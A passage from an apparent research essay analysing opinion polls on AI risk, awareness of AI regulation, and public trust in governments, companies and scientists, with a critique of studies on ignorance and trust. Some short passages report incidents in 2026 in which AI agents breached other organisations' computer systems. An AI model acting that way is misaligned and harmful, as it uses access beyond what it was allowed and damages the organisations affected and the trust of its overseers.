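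| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good to society | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% |
| Pew Research Center | AI will lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years | 64% (Aug 2024) | 71% (June) |
| Rutgers University | Angry about AI | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (August) |

Pew's main question may miss some of the recent rise in concern. Respondents say only which feeling is stronger, so a person who was mildly worried in 2023 and is badly worried now gives the same answer both times. Concern can also fall. In Gallup's surveys, attitudes improved between 2023 and 2025 before they worsened again.

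Young adults account for much of the recent rise in concern. Pew found that 55 per cent of people under 30 were more concerned than excited in June 2026, the first time a majority had said so. In the Gallup survey, the share of 18-to-29-year-olds who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27 per cent in 2024 to 47 per cent in 2026. Young adults have also heard the most about AI, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain their dislike of it.

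### How many people fear a catastrophe

In a May 2026 survey reported by Laughlin, Morning Consult asked 1,048 US adults which of 16 criticisms of American AI companies they agreed with. Respondents most often agreed that the companies' products had spread misinformation (39 per cent) and threatened people's jobs (38 per cent). A third agreed that the companies misused personal data. Only 20 per cent agreed that there was "a real risk their products will cause the end of human civilization", which tied for last place.

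Five months later, an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll asked 2,545 adults to rate several possible consequences of AI's growth. A third saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. This was again the least common fear on the list, while the most common was that AI would hack secure computer systems (73 per cent), followed by the loss of many jobs (65 per cent), people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62 per cent) and greater economic inequality (54 per cent). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction (40 per cent compared with 24 per cent).

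A difference in question format could account for nearly all of the apparent rise in fear of extinction, from 20 to 33 per cent, over a summer of AI security incidents. The first poll let people pick statements from a long list, and people tend to pick fewer items that way than when they have to judge each one, as in the second poll. Fear for jobs rose from 38 to 65 per cent between the same polls, so both fears were about 1.7 times as high in October. But a year earlier, when Reuters and Ipsos asked about permanent job losses as a separate worry, 71 per cent were already concerned, according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025).

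Far more Americans worry that AI will harm people than think it is likely to kill everyone. In January 2026, 69 per cent of Americans thought that AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful to people, and 17 per cent thought it would be mostly beneficial, according to Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026). In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll of 2,051 adults, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that humans would use the models to harm others.

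### What wording does to the numbers

Two polls from the spring of 2026 put the share of Americans "concerned" about AI at 80 and 47 per cent, but they used different questions. Quinnipiac University asked people how concerned they were, with four answers from "very" to "not at all", and the 80 per cent combines "very" (38 per cent) with "somewhat" (42 per cent). Just over a week later, YouGov (2026) gave 1,099 adult citizens a list of feelings about advances in AI and let them select as many as they liked. "Concerned" was selected by 47 per cent, and "cautious", the most common choice, by 54 per cent. Both polls can be quoted accurately, so a writer can make the public seem alarmed or calm by choosing between them.

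Offering a middle option makes a similar difference. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in February and March, 57 per cent said the costs of AI outweighed the benefits and 34 per cent said the reverse (The Washington Times, 2026). Quinnipiac got nearly the same split, 55 to 34, when it asked about harm and good in daily life. When Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 52 per cent chose that answer, 39 per cent said more harm and 9 per cent said more good. Many of the people who choose the negative answer to a two-way question are probably ambivalent about AI.

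Mentioning AI in a survey question can raise the level of concern people report. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research found that 52 per cent of respondents were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year, while 56 per cent were concerned about this happening "because of artificial intelligence". The second figure shouldn't be higher than the first, because losing a job to AI is only one way to lose a job. With 6,594 respondents, chance is an unlikely explanation. Some people seem to have been reacting to AI itself rather than judging how secure their family's jobs were.

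The same company asked two questions about optimism and got opposite results. Slightly more people were optimistic (44 per cent) than pessimistic (41 per cent) about the "future development" of AI. About AI's long-term impact on society as a whole, 18 per cent were optimistic and 39 per cent pessimistic, with many unsure.

These questions all mention AI first, whereas Gallup regularly asks Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. The leading answers in 2026 were the economy and the government, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026). At its peak in January, 32 per cent named the government, Congress or politicians. AI isn't among the main answers that GZERO describes, yet a third of Americans see a high risk of extinction when a pollster suggests it. This is partly because one question is about the whole country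 and the other only about AI. But anyone who worried most about human extinction could have named it as the country's biggest problem.

A fairer test would be an open question about AI alone. Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* (2026) describes one attempt, in which 1,087 adults spoke their answers into a microphone between 23 March and 3 April. The company's main finding was that Americans use AI and see its potential, but that concern is widespread. So people express concern about AI even when pollsters don't give them a list of fears to choose from.

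### Where AI ranks among political issues

In early 2026, Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues in importance to the public, though AI had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. The company works for Democrats and was arguing for economic populism, but AI's low ranking is more believable because it didn't support that argument.

AI looks more prominent in Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), a survey of 5,062 adults between 28 September and 4 October. Half were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, about the same share as for people being unable to find work (48 per cent) and far more than for the stock market (21 per cent). Many more were very concerned about energy prices (74 per cent), food and consumer goods (73 per cent), healthcare (69 per cent) and housing (66 per cent). The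 survey is only a rough guide to salience, because respondents could be very concerned about everything, while in an election they have to choose.

In October, Gallup asked 1,057 registered voters how important each of 11 issues was to their vote in the midterms. Half called the economy extremely important, half said the same of healthcare, and 47 per cent said so of the war in Iran, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*. Climate change came last at 29 per cent. AI does not appear in the reported results, and Gallup may not have asked about it. If so, its absence is better evidence of what Gallup expected to matter than of what voters care about.

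Campaigns did take up one part of AI policy, the building of data centres, which are warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 65 per cent of Americans opposed having one in their community. Of these opponents, 72 per cent gave electricity costs as a reason, 64 per cent water use and 41 per cent noise. In October's ABC poll, 72 per cent opposed a local data centre. A candidate can win votes by opposing a data centre without mentioning AGI. Fear of AI may also add to the opposition, but respondents could not give it as a reason in the Quinnipiac poll, which offered only those three.

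### Polls since the summer's incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' breaches in July 2026, and more disclosures followed in August and September. The cleanest way to measure the effect on public opinion would be to ask the same question in the same way before and after, but the major polls published since then mostly don't allow this. Pew's latest result on concern and excitement about AI, for instance, is from June.

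Comparing different pollsters' results can be misleading. In January, 57 per cent of Americans told Blue Rose that AI was moving too fast. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71 per cent said so in an Economist/YouGov poll in May. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports 64 per cent in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The pollsters offered different answers, which is a likelier explanation for these differences than a trend in which people calmed down after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. Blue Rose had an option for people who weren't sure, and 15 per cent chose it. The three answers in the AP-NORC report add up to 99 per cent, which leaves almost no room for people who weren't sure.

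Some results in the October polls hint that the public noticed the incidents. Hacking topped the list of risks in the ABC poll, ahead of jobs, which usually worry people most. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure that AI stays under human control, roughly as many as wanted it to protect workers. But Morning Consult's list in May had no statement about hacking, so there is nothing to compare the 73 per cent with. Concern was high both before and after July, and it may have grown, but these polls can't show by how much.

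There is even less evidence that the public came to see AI as a more important issue. In the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 46 per cent of Americans named terrorism as the country's top problem, according to GZERO Media. Its account of Gallup's results up to August 2026 shows nothing of that size for AI. Other concerns also grew in the autumn. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were very concerned about energy prices rose from 60 per cent in July to 74 per cent in early October, and the share very concerned about the price of food and consumer goods rose from 66 to 73 per cent. AI could have become more important to voters over those months and still have fallen behind other issues.

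### Why worried people can look complacent

Politicians learn what people care about mainly from votes, letters, donations and protests, and a worry that always ranks fifth on someone's list doesn't show up in any of them. Suppose 80 of 100 voters are concerned about AI, and each voter writes to their member of Congress about one issue. If 78 of the 80 write about prices, healthcare or the war, the office receives two letters about AI. Its staff could reasonably conclude that hardly anyone is worried about AI. An AI safety writer who sees how few people raise the issue might conclude that they trust someone to handle the problem.

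The surveys suggest several other reasons for the silence. One is that people expect the harm to fall on somebody else. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 70 per cent thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 per cent of employed people were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete. That was up from 21 per cent a year earlier, so people may be becoming less confident that they will be spared. Another reason is that people expect AI to progress slowly, so the worst risks seem to lie beyond the next election.

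Voters may also see no way to act on their concern by voting. Few Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, and someone who sees no difference between the parties on an issue has little reason to vote on it. Most people in the CBS News poll wanted AI development to slow down, which is harder to turn into a slogan than a demand to stop. Very few wanted to stop it completely, partly because respondents thought the United States had to compete with China.

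Some people also feel helpless. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was losing jobs, including his own. He also brought up *The Terminator*, the film in which robots come back to kill people. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said, in the version of the story that Boston 25 News carried. Nothing he said suggests that he believes responsible people are in charge.

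## What people believe about existing rules and the institutions behind them

Few people know of any rule that applies to AI. Most Americans have little confidence in their government to regulate it, and most have little confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. These findings are evidence against the idea that the public trusts whoever is in charge, but they don't rule it out. Someone who distrusts politicians and executives can still assume that the law requires companies to test their models, or that the engineers know what they are doing. Pollsters have rarely asked about either assumption.

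### Who knows of any rule

The best data on awareness come from a University of Melbourne survey partly funded by the consulting firm KPMG. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues questioned 48,340 people online in 47 countries, with at least 1,001 in each, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Overall, 83 per cent were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy that applied to AI where they lived. Awareness ranged from 5 per cent in the Czech Republic to 49 per cent in China. Among rich countries, it was highest in Norway, at 32 per cent, and under 17 per cent in most others. A summary of the American results, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives a US figure of 11 per cent.

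President Biden's executive order on AI was still in force when Americans answered the survey, and the EU's AI Act had become law the previous August. Yet people in countries covered by the Act were no more aware of AI rules than people in other rich countries. The researchers attribute this to timing, because the Act's first obligations applied only from February 2025. Timing explains why Europeans hadn't noticed any effects, but not why so few had heard of the law. Awareness may well be higher now that more of the Act applies and California has its own AI law.

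People who know about AI rules tend to be interested in AI. In the Melbourne study, awareness rose with AI training and self-rated knowledge, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.42 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which analyses a representative German survey from 2023, found that interest and information-seeking were the main influences on awareness.

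A person who doesn't know of any particular rule may still believe that rules exist. The pharmacist in the earlier example, who assumes that AI models go through something like a drug trial, might say she knows of no AI law, or say she knows of one but have in mind a law that doesn't exist. The awareness figures can't be used to distinguish her from a person who is sure that no rules exist.

### People who feel protected without knowing of a rule

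The same study measured whether people thought existing protections were good enough. Respondents rated four statements on a seven-point scale: that there is adequate regulation, that current law helps make the use of AI safe, that governance processes protect against problems, and that there are enough safeguards to make them feel comfortable. On average, 43 per cent agreed, 38 per cent disagreed and 19 per cent were neutral. Americans were much less satisfied, with 29 per cent agreeing and 54 per cent disagreeing.

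The published results don't show how many people thought the safeguards adequate while knowing of no rule, but simple arithmetic sets limits on the number. Take 100 Americans, of whom 29 think the safeguards adequate and 11 know of a rule. Even if all 11 are among the 29, another 18 feel protected without knowing of any rule. If none of the 11 are, the number is 29. In general, if a share *a* is aware of a rule and a share *s* thinks safeguards adequate, the share *u* who think so while aware of none must satisfy

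max(0, s − a) ≤ u ≤ min(s, 1 − a)

| Country | Aware of any AI rule (*a*) | Think safeguards adequate (*s*) | Think so while aware of no rule (*u*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11% | 29% | 18–29% |
| Australia | 10% | 30% | 20–30% |
| New Zealand | 6% | 23% | 17–23% |
| Czech Republic | 5% | 36% | 31–36% |
| Norway | 32% | 51% | 19–51% |
| China | 49% | 69% | 20–51% |
| All 47 countries | 17% | 43% | 26–43% |

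The range is wider where more people know of a rule. If awareness and satisfaction were unrelated, the figure would be about 26 per cent in the United States (0.29 × 0.89) and 35 per cent in China (0.69 × 0.51). The true figures are probably a little lower, because people who know more about AI tend both to have heard of rules and to trust the technology.

These limits are approximate because the satisfaction figure averages four statements, so the 29 per cent of Americans are not a single group, and each national figure has a margin of error of about 3 points. Each respondent also answered questions about only one of four subjects: AI in general, generative AI, AI in healthcare or AI in human resources. None of these subjects is specifically about frontier developers' newest models, and someone who thinks that hospitals use AI under strict rules may be right.

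Still, at least a sixth of Americans, and perhaps more than a quarter, seem to feel protected without knowing of anything that protects them. Their reassurance is unfounded, but none of them has to believe anything false about the law. A Czech who has never heard of the AI Act but assumes that the EU must have some law on AI is correct. An American who assumes the same about federal law has much less to back it up, but the survey counts both in the same way. Others in this group may be thinking of a chatbot's refusal to answer dangerous questions, or may consider AI fairly harmless and in need of few safeguards.

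Of every 100 Americans, 54 disagreed that safeguards were adequate. At most 11 of those 54 knew of a rule, so at least 43 judged the safeguards inadequate without knowing of any. Their view is easier to defend than that of people who felt protected without knowing of a rule, because never having heard of a protection is some reason to doubt that it exists.

### What people mean by "adequate"

Opinions about AI safeguards seem to reflect how people feel about AI at least as much as what they know about the law. In the Melbourne study, satisfaction with safeguards correlated with trust in AI systems (r = 0.67). The researchers regard good regulation as a source of trust, but people who like AI may also be more inclined to agree with favourable statements about it. A single survey can't show whether satisfaction with safeguards leads to trust or trust leads to satisfaction.

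In Germany, for example, the researchers asked the same questions in 2022 and 2024. The share of Germans who thought AI safeguards were adequate fell from 41 to 31 per cent, although the EU adopted the AI Act in between, and the share who were concerned about the risks of AI rose from 65 to 79 per cent. Germans' desire for protection apparently grew faster than their awareness of the protection they were getting.

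In six countries (India, Nigeria, China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt), about two-thirds or more of respondents considered the safeguards adequate. The claim that the public feels protected looks much stronger in these countries, but some respondents may have agreed with whatever they read. In the Emirates, 57 per cent agreed that AI regulation is needed, and a majority also agreed that there is too much of it. The two shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so some people must have agreed with both statements. A person can consistently want some rules but fewer than exist, but that is an unusual position. In China and other authoritarian countries, some people may also hesitate to criticise the government's rules in a survey.

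The samples in emerging economies overrepresented university graduates, and those in China, Egypt and Nigeria also overrepresented city-dwellers. Gillespie and colleagues found that age and education did not explain the differences between countries.

### What pollsters haven't asked

AI safety writers complain that people believe the law already requires frontier developers to test their models for safety. The most direct way to measure this belief is to ask about it in a poll, but no published poll seems to have done so. Without one, nobody knows whether 5 or 50 per cent of Americans wrongly think that a dangerous model would need official approval before release.

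Pollsters usually ask what the law should require. In the *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from AIPI, an advocacy group, voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, by 65 to 22 per cent. Some of those who chose required review may have thought it would be a change and others that it was already in place, but both groups would have given the same answer.

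The wording of a survey question can suggest that AI rules already exist. Gallup asked Americans to choose between maintaining rules for AI safety and data security, and developing AI as quickly as possible even if this meant fewer rules. Only 9 per cent chose speed. Asking about maintaining rules implies that they are already in place, but Gallup did not explore which rules people wanted to keep. Someone who had never thought about AI law could have come away believing that the United States had a set of safety rules in need of protection.

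A better poll would give people a list of requirements and ask whether each one is the law where they live, with "don't know" as an option. For Californians, the list could include a real requirement for AI developers, such as publishing a safety framework, and a made-up one, such as getting a government licence before training a model. If 40 per cent said the licence was required, that would strongly support the claim about false reassurance. If most people said "don't know", many of them have probably never formed a belief about oversight. Researchers have neglected even the link between the public's view of AI risks and its trust in those who govern and build AI, according to *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses a US survey from 2023.

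### Expecting a regulator and believing in one

Gillespie and colleagues report that three in four people "expect" international laws on AI and that 64 per cent expect a dedicated, independent AI regulator. But respondents rated the statement that AI systems "should be regulated by" each kind of body, so these figures measure what people want, not whether they think such laws or a regulator exist or are coming.

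Respondents could agree with as many options as they liked, and majorities supported international law (76 per cent), joint regulation by government and industry (71), national government or existing regulators (69), the industry itself (65) and a new independent regulator (64). People who support all five presumably want somebody to regulate AI but have no fixed idea of who it should be. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a similar result from a Fox News poll, in which most American voters wanted a careful approach but agreed little about who should regulate.

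Questions about responsibility are ambiguous too. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, 54 per cent said the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, compared with 51 per cent for the federal government and 39 per cent for state governments (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). A voter might choose the industry because its engineers understand AI best, or because companies should fix the problems they cause. Only the first reason involves any confidence in the companies. Few of these voters can have thought the matter was already being handled, since 77 per cent considered it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation.

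### How Americans rate their government

Confidence here means expecting an institution to do its job on AI, whether or not the respondent knows what that job involves. Polls consistently show that Americans have little confidence in the federal government on AI.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65 per cent of 1,330 adult citizens surveyed between 17 February and 20 March thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 26 per cent thought it had done about the right amount and 8 per cent too much. The center's *AI Topline* (2026), which gives the detailed results, shows that 39 per cent of Republicans and 14 per cent of Democrats were satisfied with the amount. The overall 26 per cent is close to the 29 per cent of Americans who thought safeguards adequate in the Melbourne study, although the questions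 were quite different. Roughly a quarter to a third of Americans therefore seem content with current AI regulation.

Pessimism about AI doesn't fully explain the demand for more regulation. Among people who expected AI's impact over the next decade to be equally positive and negative, 57 per cent said the government had done too little. Among those who expected a very positive impact, 43 per cent said the same, although this group had only 84 people and a margin of error of about 11 points.

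A June poll by the Center Square, reported by Columbia Gorge News (2026), found that 53 per cent of Democrats, 41 per cent of independents and 37 per cent of Republicans thought there was too little regulation of AI, lower than Annenberg's figures of 77, 72 and 53 per cent. Annenberg asked what the government had done, while the Center Square's results concern how much regulation there is. It is also easy to say that the government has done too little about almost anything. Only about 1 per cent of Annenberg's respondents were unsure, which is surprising given how few people can name a rule on AI.

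Other polls asked whether the government could or would do the job:

- **Fox News.** In January 2026, 63 per cent of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and 36 per cent had some.
- **CBS News and YouGov.** In May 2026, two-thirds of 2,064 adults thought government policy would probably or certainly not make sure that people use AI appropriately, according to CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). Democrats and independents mostly took this view, while Republicans were divided.
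- **Pew Research Center.** In February 2026, 67 per cent of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

Confidence in the government fell from 39 per cent in the 2023 Fox poll to 36 per cent in the 2026 poll, but with about 1,000 people in each, chance alone could produce a difference of 4 points. Fox News described the view as largely consistent, which is more sensible than Draeger's (2026) conclusion from the same polls, in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, that Americans increasingly doubt the government.

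Voters' distrust depends on who is president. *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026) compares results from 2024 with a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, about a year after Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
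| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Democrats' distrust of the government rose by 20 points and Republicans' fell by 9. No federal law set safety requirements for frontier models in either year, so many people were probably giving their opinion of the president. But in both years, more than half of each party lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI well, including Democrats under Biden and Republicans under Trump.

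Of eight policy areas, AI regulation divided the parties least when Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump. It also had the largest share of respondents who thought there would have been no difference (24 per cent). Matt Levendusky, a University of Pennsylvania professor who works on the survey, said that the public "is waiting to see what politicians will do".

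### Whether people trust companies more

The Pew table shows slightly less distrust of companies than of the government, but when a pollster asked Americans to compare the government with one company, more chose the government. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 adults, conducted during a public dispute between Anthropic and the government over the safety of a new model. Asked whom they trusted more to judge whether AI models were safe, 30 per cent chose the government and 14 per cent Anthropic. Verasight's summary is that Americans trust the government twice as much, but most respondents, 56 per cent, chose neither.

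Forty-nine per cent thought the US government should have the final say in a dispute over safety, compared with 15 per cent for AI companies. More people would let the government decide than trust its judgement. This is reasonable, since voters can remove a government but not a company's board.

Pew's and Verasight's results differ, but both could be right. Pew asked separately about regulating AI effectively and developing it responsibly, and a person might expect the government to write very bad rules but still prefer its judgement to that of a company selling the product. Many Americans also suspect the companies' motives. Only 9 per cent of Verasight's respondents thought that AI companies proposed regulations because they genuinely wanted to protect the public, while 43 per cent thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies. In the CBS News poll, large majorities thought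 that companies encouraged people to use AI in order to gain power and replace workers. Smaller majorities thought that companies also did so to advance science and make tasks simpler, so most people don't think the companies' motives are wholly bad.

### Trust in scientists

Distrust of politicians and executives would fit easily with the claim about responsible adults if people thought that scientists had the problem in hand. The Melbourne study comes closest to testing this. It asked how much confidence people had in several kinds of institution to develop and use AI in the public's best interests. These are the results for rich countries:

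| Institution | Low confidence | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutions | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| Healthcare institutions | 22% | 37% | 41% |
| Big technology companies | 36% | 34% | 30% |
| Commercial organisations | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| Government | 42% | 32% | 26% |

The study describes 64 per cent of people in rich countries as confident in big technology companies, but that figure combines "moderate" and "high" confidence. Only 30 per cent had high confidence, compared with 55 per cent in emerging economies.

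People have the most confidence in universities, which don't train the most capable models. Companies employ many of the scientists who do that work, so people who think frontier research happens in universities may be reassured by institutions with little control over it. The survey question also covers both developing and using AI, so a respondent could have been thinking of cancer research. The high score for universities shows that distrust of the government and companies doesn't extend to everyone who works on AI, but it doesn't show that people believe anyone can control a superintelligence.

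According to Pew, 67 per cent of Americans have little or no confidence in the government and 59 per cent have little or none in companies. Most Americans may not distrust both, since the share who do could be anywhere from 26 per cent (67 + 59 − 100) to 59 per cent. If the two opinions were unrelated, it would be about 40 per cent, and the real figure is probably higher because people who distrust one institution tend to distrust others.

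So between 41 and 74 per cent of Americans did not say they distrust both the government and the companies. Some of them had no opinion. Others may distrust the government but think that companies are careful, or distrust the companies but count on the government to stop them. These people might still rely on one institution, which is enough to make them feel that somebody is in charge. Pew could work out how many people distrust both from the data it already has.

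### Trust in one's own country

Americans trust their country to regulate AI less than people in most of the countries Pew surveyed. Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* reports that in the median country of 25, 55 per cent trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 32 per cent did not. In the United States, 44 per cent did and 47 per cent did not, according to Inside Telecom's *Nobody Trusts Anyone to Regulate AI, Research Finds*. Despite that title, most people in most of the countries trusted their own country to regulate AI. India had the highest share at 89 per cent, including 71 per cent who trusted their country "a lot", and Greece had the lowest at 22 per cent. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States in early 2025, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

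The American figures vary with the survey. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index as finding that 31 per cent of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, against a global average of 54 per cent. This figure can't come from the Pew survey, in which the American share was higher and Greece ranked below the United States. Pew's own surveys found that 47 per cent of Americans distrusted their country on AI regulation in early 2025, but that 62 per cent in 2024 and 67 per cent in 2026 had little or no confidence in the government. This gap more likely reflects different wording than a brief rise in trust.

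Outside the United States, many people trust their country to regulate AI but don't think it has done enough yet. About two-thirds or more of people in Germany, the Netherlands, Australia and Israel told Pew they trusted their country to regulate AI. Yet in the Melbourne study, which finished just as Pew's interviews were starting, only 30 to 36 per cent of people in those four countries thought existing safeguards were adequate. The Melbourne survey's neutral option doesn't explain the whole gap, because none of the four countries would have reached two-thirds even if every neutral respondent had agreed.

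These people probably expect their government to catch up. A German who says that current rules are too weak but that Germany will regulate AI properly may still do nothing, because she thinks the people responsible will eventually act. This attitude is closer to what AI safety writers describe than anything in the American polls. A survey that asked only about current rules would record her as dissatisfied.

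Her government also has limited reach, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese. In Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), a median of 53 per cent trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. Many people outside the United States therefore trust a government that can't stop an American company's training run but distrust the US government, which could pass a law to do so.

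### Which of the five beliefs people hold

Polls suggest that most Americans do not believe AI companies put safety first, and the evidence is stronger than it is against the other beliefs discussed here. Most Americans have little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and hardly any think the companies' proposals for regulation are sincere attempts to protect the public. The belief that companies put safety first may be common in India, China, Nigeria, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, where over 90 per cent have at least moderate confidence in big technology companies.

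People's beliefs about competence depend on the institution. Most Americans didn't expect the government to regulate AI effectively under either president, while people in many other countries do expect this of their own government. Confidence in universities supports a weaker belief, that capable and well-meaning scientists work on AI somewhere. But none of these surveys measured whether people think the engineers at OpenAI or Google DeepMind know what they are doing, and a person can think a company is greedy but its engineers are brilliant.

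Whether people believe that binding rules exist remains untested. Neither ignorance of particular rules nor dissatisfaction with them shows that people think there are none, since someone can call the law inadequate while imagining that it is far stricter than it is. The evidence does support the more modest claim that a minority of Americans, and larger groups elsewhere, feel protected without knowing of any rule.

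The surveys contain little evidence on whether people think enough others are paying attention. Since 65 per cent of Americans think the government has done too little, most of them probably don't believe that a large team of officials is watching over AI. They may still assume that researchers or journalists would raise the alarm.

None of these polls measures whether people think a technical solution exists or is on the way. Most Americans want the government to make sure AI stays under human control, but they could want this even if they believe researchers already know how to control AI and only need someone to make companies use the method.

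## Why people might assume that someone is in charge

A minority of Americans feel protected from AI without knowing of any rule that protects them. Psychologists and economists have several explanations for why people who know little about a problem might trust someone else to handle it. They developed most of these for other subjects, such as energy, recessions and house fires. Each explanation has several steps, and it applies to AI only if every step holds for AI.

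### Feeling ignorant and trusting the government

Shepherd and Kay (2012) argue in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance* that people who feel ignorant about an issue often avoid learning more about it. Suppose a woman reads an article about AI that she can't follow. Feeling ignorant makes her feel helpless, so she feels dependent on the government to deal with the problem. Depending on a government she thought incompetent would be uncomfortable, so she comes to trust it more. She then avoids news that might damage that trust, so she stays ignorant.

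This account builds on compensatory control theory, which holds that people who feel they lack control come to trust outside authorities more. Shepherd and Kay tested it in five studies, none of them about AI. In four of them, participants read either a simple description or a complex one full of technical terms. In the table, d is the difference between the two groups in standard deviations. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

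| Study | Participants | Subject | Main result | p-value (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 students in Canada | Two experimental fusion technologies | Trust in government was 6.31 after the complex text and 5.39 after the simple one (d = 0.61) | 0.04 |
| 2 | 46 students in Canada | A biofuel | Trust was 5.37 and 4.53 (d = 0.61) | 0.05 |
| 3 | 163 Americans | A future oil shortage | People who found energy policy complex wanted to avoid bad news, but only if the shortage was near | 0.05 |
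| 4 | 197 Americans | The recession | Among those hit hardest, the complex text increased avoidance of negative articles (d = 0.34) and vague ones (d = 0.35) | 0.02 |
| 5 | 58 Canadians | The recession | Trust was 4.94 and 3.66 (d = 0.75); avoidance was 3.12 and 2.40 (d = 0.72) | 0.01 |

Trust is on a nine-point scale throughout, and avoidance in Study 5 is on a seven-point scale.

Study 2 also measured dependence by asking participants to rate how well various pictures represented the relationship between the public and the government. Those who had read the complex text rated pictures of dependence as a better fit (5.13 compared with 4.28), and this statistically accounted for part of the rise in trust.

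In Study 3, the researchers asked people how complex they found the management of energy resources, then told half of them that the United States had 240 years of recoverable oil left and the other half that it had only 40. In the 40-year group, people who found the subject complex were more likely to prefer not to know how bad things were. In the 240-year group, perceived complexity made no significant difference.

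Study 4 is the best evidence that people avoid bad news in particular. Participants rated how much they wanted to read articles about the economy, based on their titles. Among people whom the recession had affected most, those who had read the complex text were less interested in negative and vague articles, but no less interested in positive ones. If they had been bored with economics, they should have lost interest in all three. However, the complex text made less affected people more interested in reading the negative articles, which the theory doesn't obviously explain. The researchers didn't measure trust in this study. They inferred that people were protecting their trust because a separate group of 62 people had rated the negative titles as the most likely to challenge the government's competence.

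Study 5 tested the whole chain. After reading the complex text, people ticked fewer things they could do to get through the recession, such as shopping at thrift stores or walking dogs for money (5.07 compared with 7.23, out of 18). They also felt more dependent on the government, trusted it more and were more inclined to avoid economic news. But the researchers controlled only which text people read. The order of the later steps rests on a statistical model fitted to data from 58 people, and a model can fit such a small sample well without being right.

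The samples were small and several p-values were close to 0.05. In Study 1, the data are compatible with anything from almost no difference in trust to a difference of about 1.8 points. If the true effects were as large as those observed, a repeat of Study 1 with the same sample size would reach p < 0.05 only about half the time, and repeats of Studies 1 and 2 would both reach it a little more than a quarter of the time. In Study 3, the crucial comparison between the near and distant shortages has a t-value of 1.95, or a p-value of about 0.053. The effects may still be real, but studies like these would not normally produce five successes in a row without some luck.

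Even if every result is sound, three features of the studies make them hard to apply to AGI. Most importantly, Shepherd and Kay told participants who was in charge. Before asking about trust in Studies 1 and 2, they explained that several Canadian agencies dealt with energy and employed scientists and policymakers. Both groups read this, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. But it meant that participants didn't have to assume a responsible body existed, which is the assumption that AI safety writers complain about.

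The shift in trust was also modest. In Study 5, the complex text raised average trust from well below the middle of the scale to almost exactly the middle, which is closer to neutrality than to strong trust. Average avoidance stayed below the middle of its scale in both groups, so people who read the complex text still leaned towards wanting to know.

In Study 3, complexity made people avoid information about a problem only when the problem seemed near. Much of the public expects AI to advance fairly slowly, so AGI may seem more like the study's oil shortage 240 years away than the one 40 years away. If the AI incidents of 2026 made the danger feel closer, the theory implies that some people would become less willing to read about it.

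### Later tests of the theory

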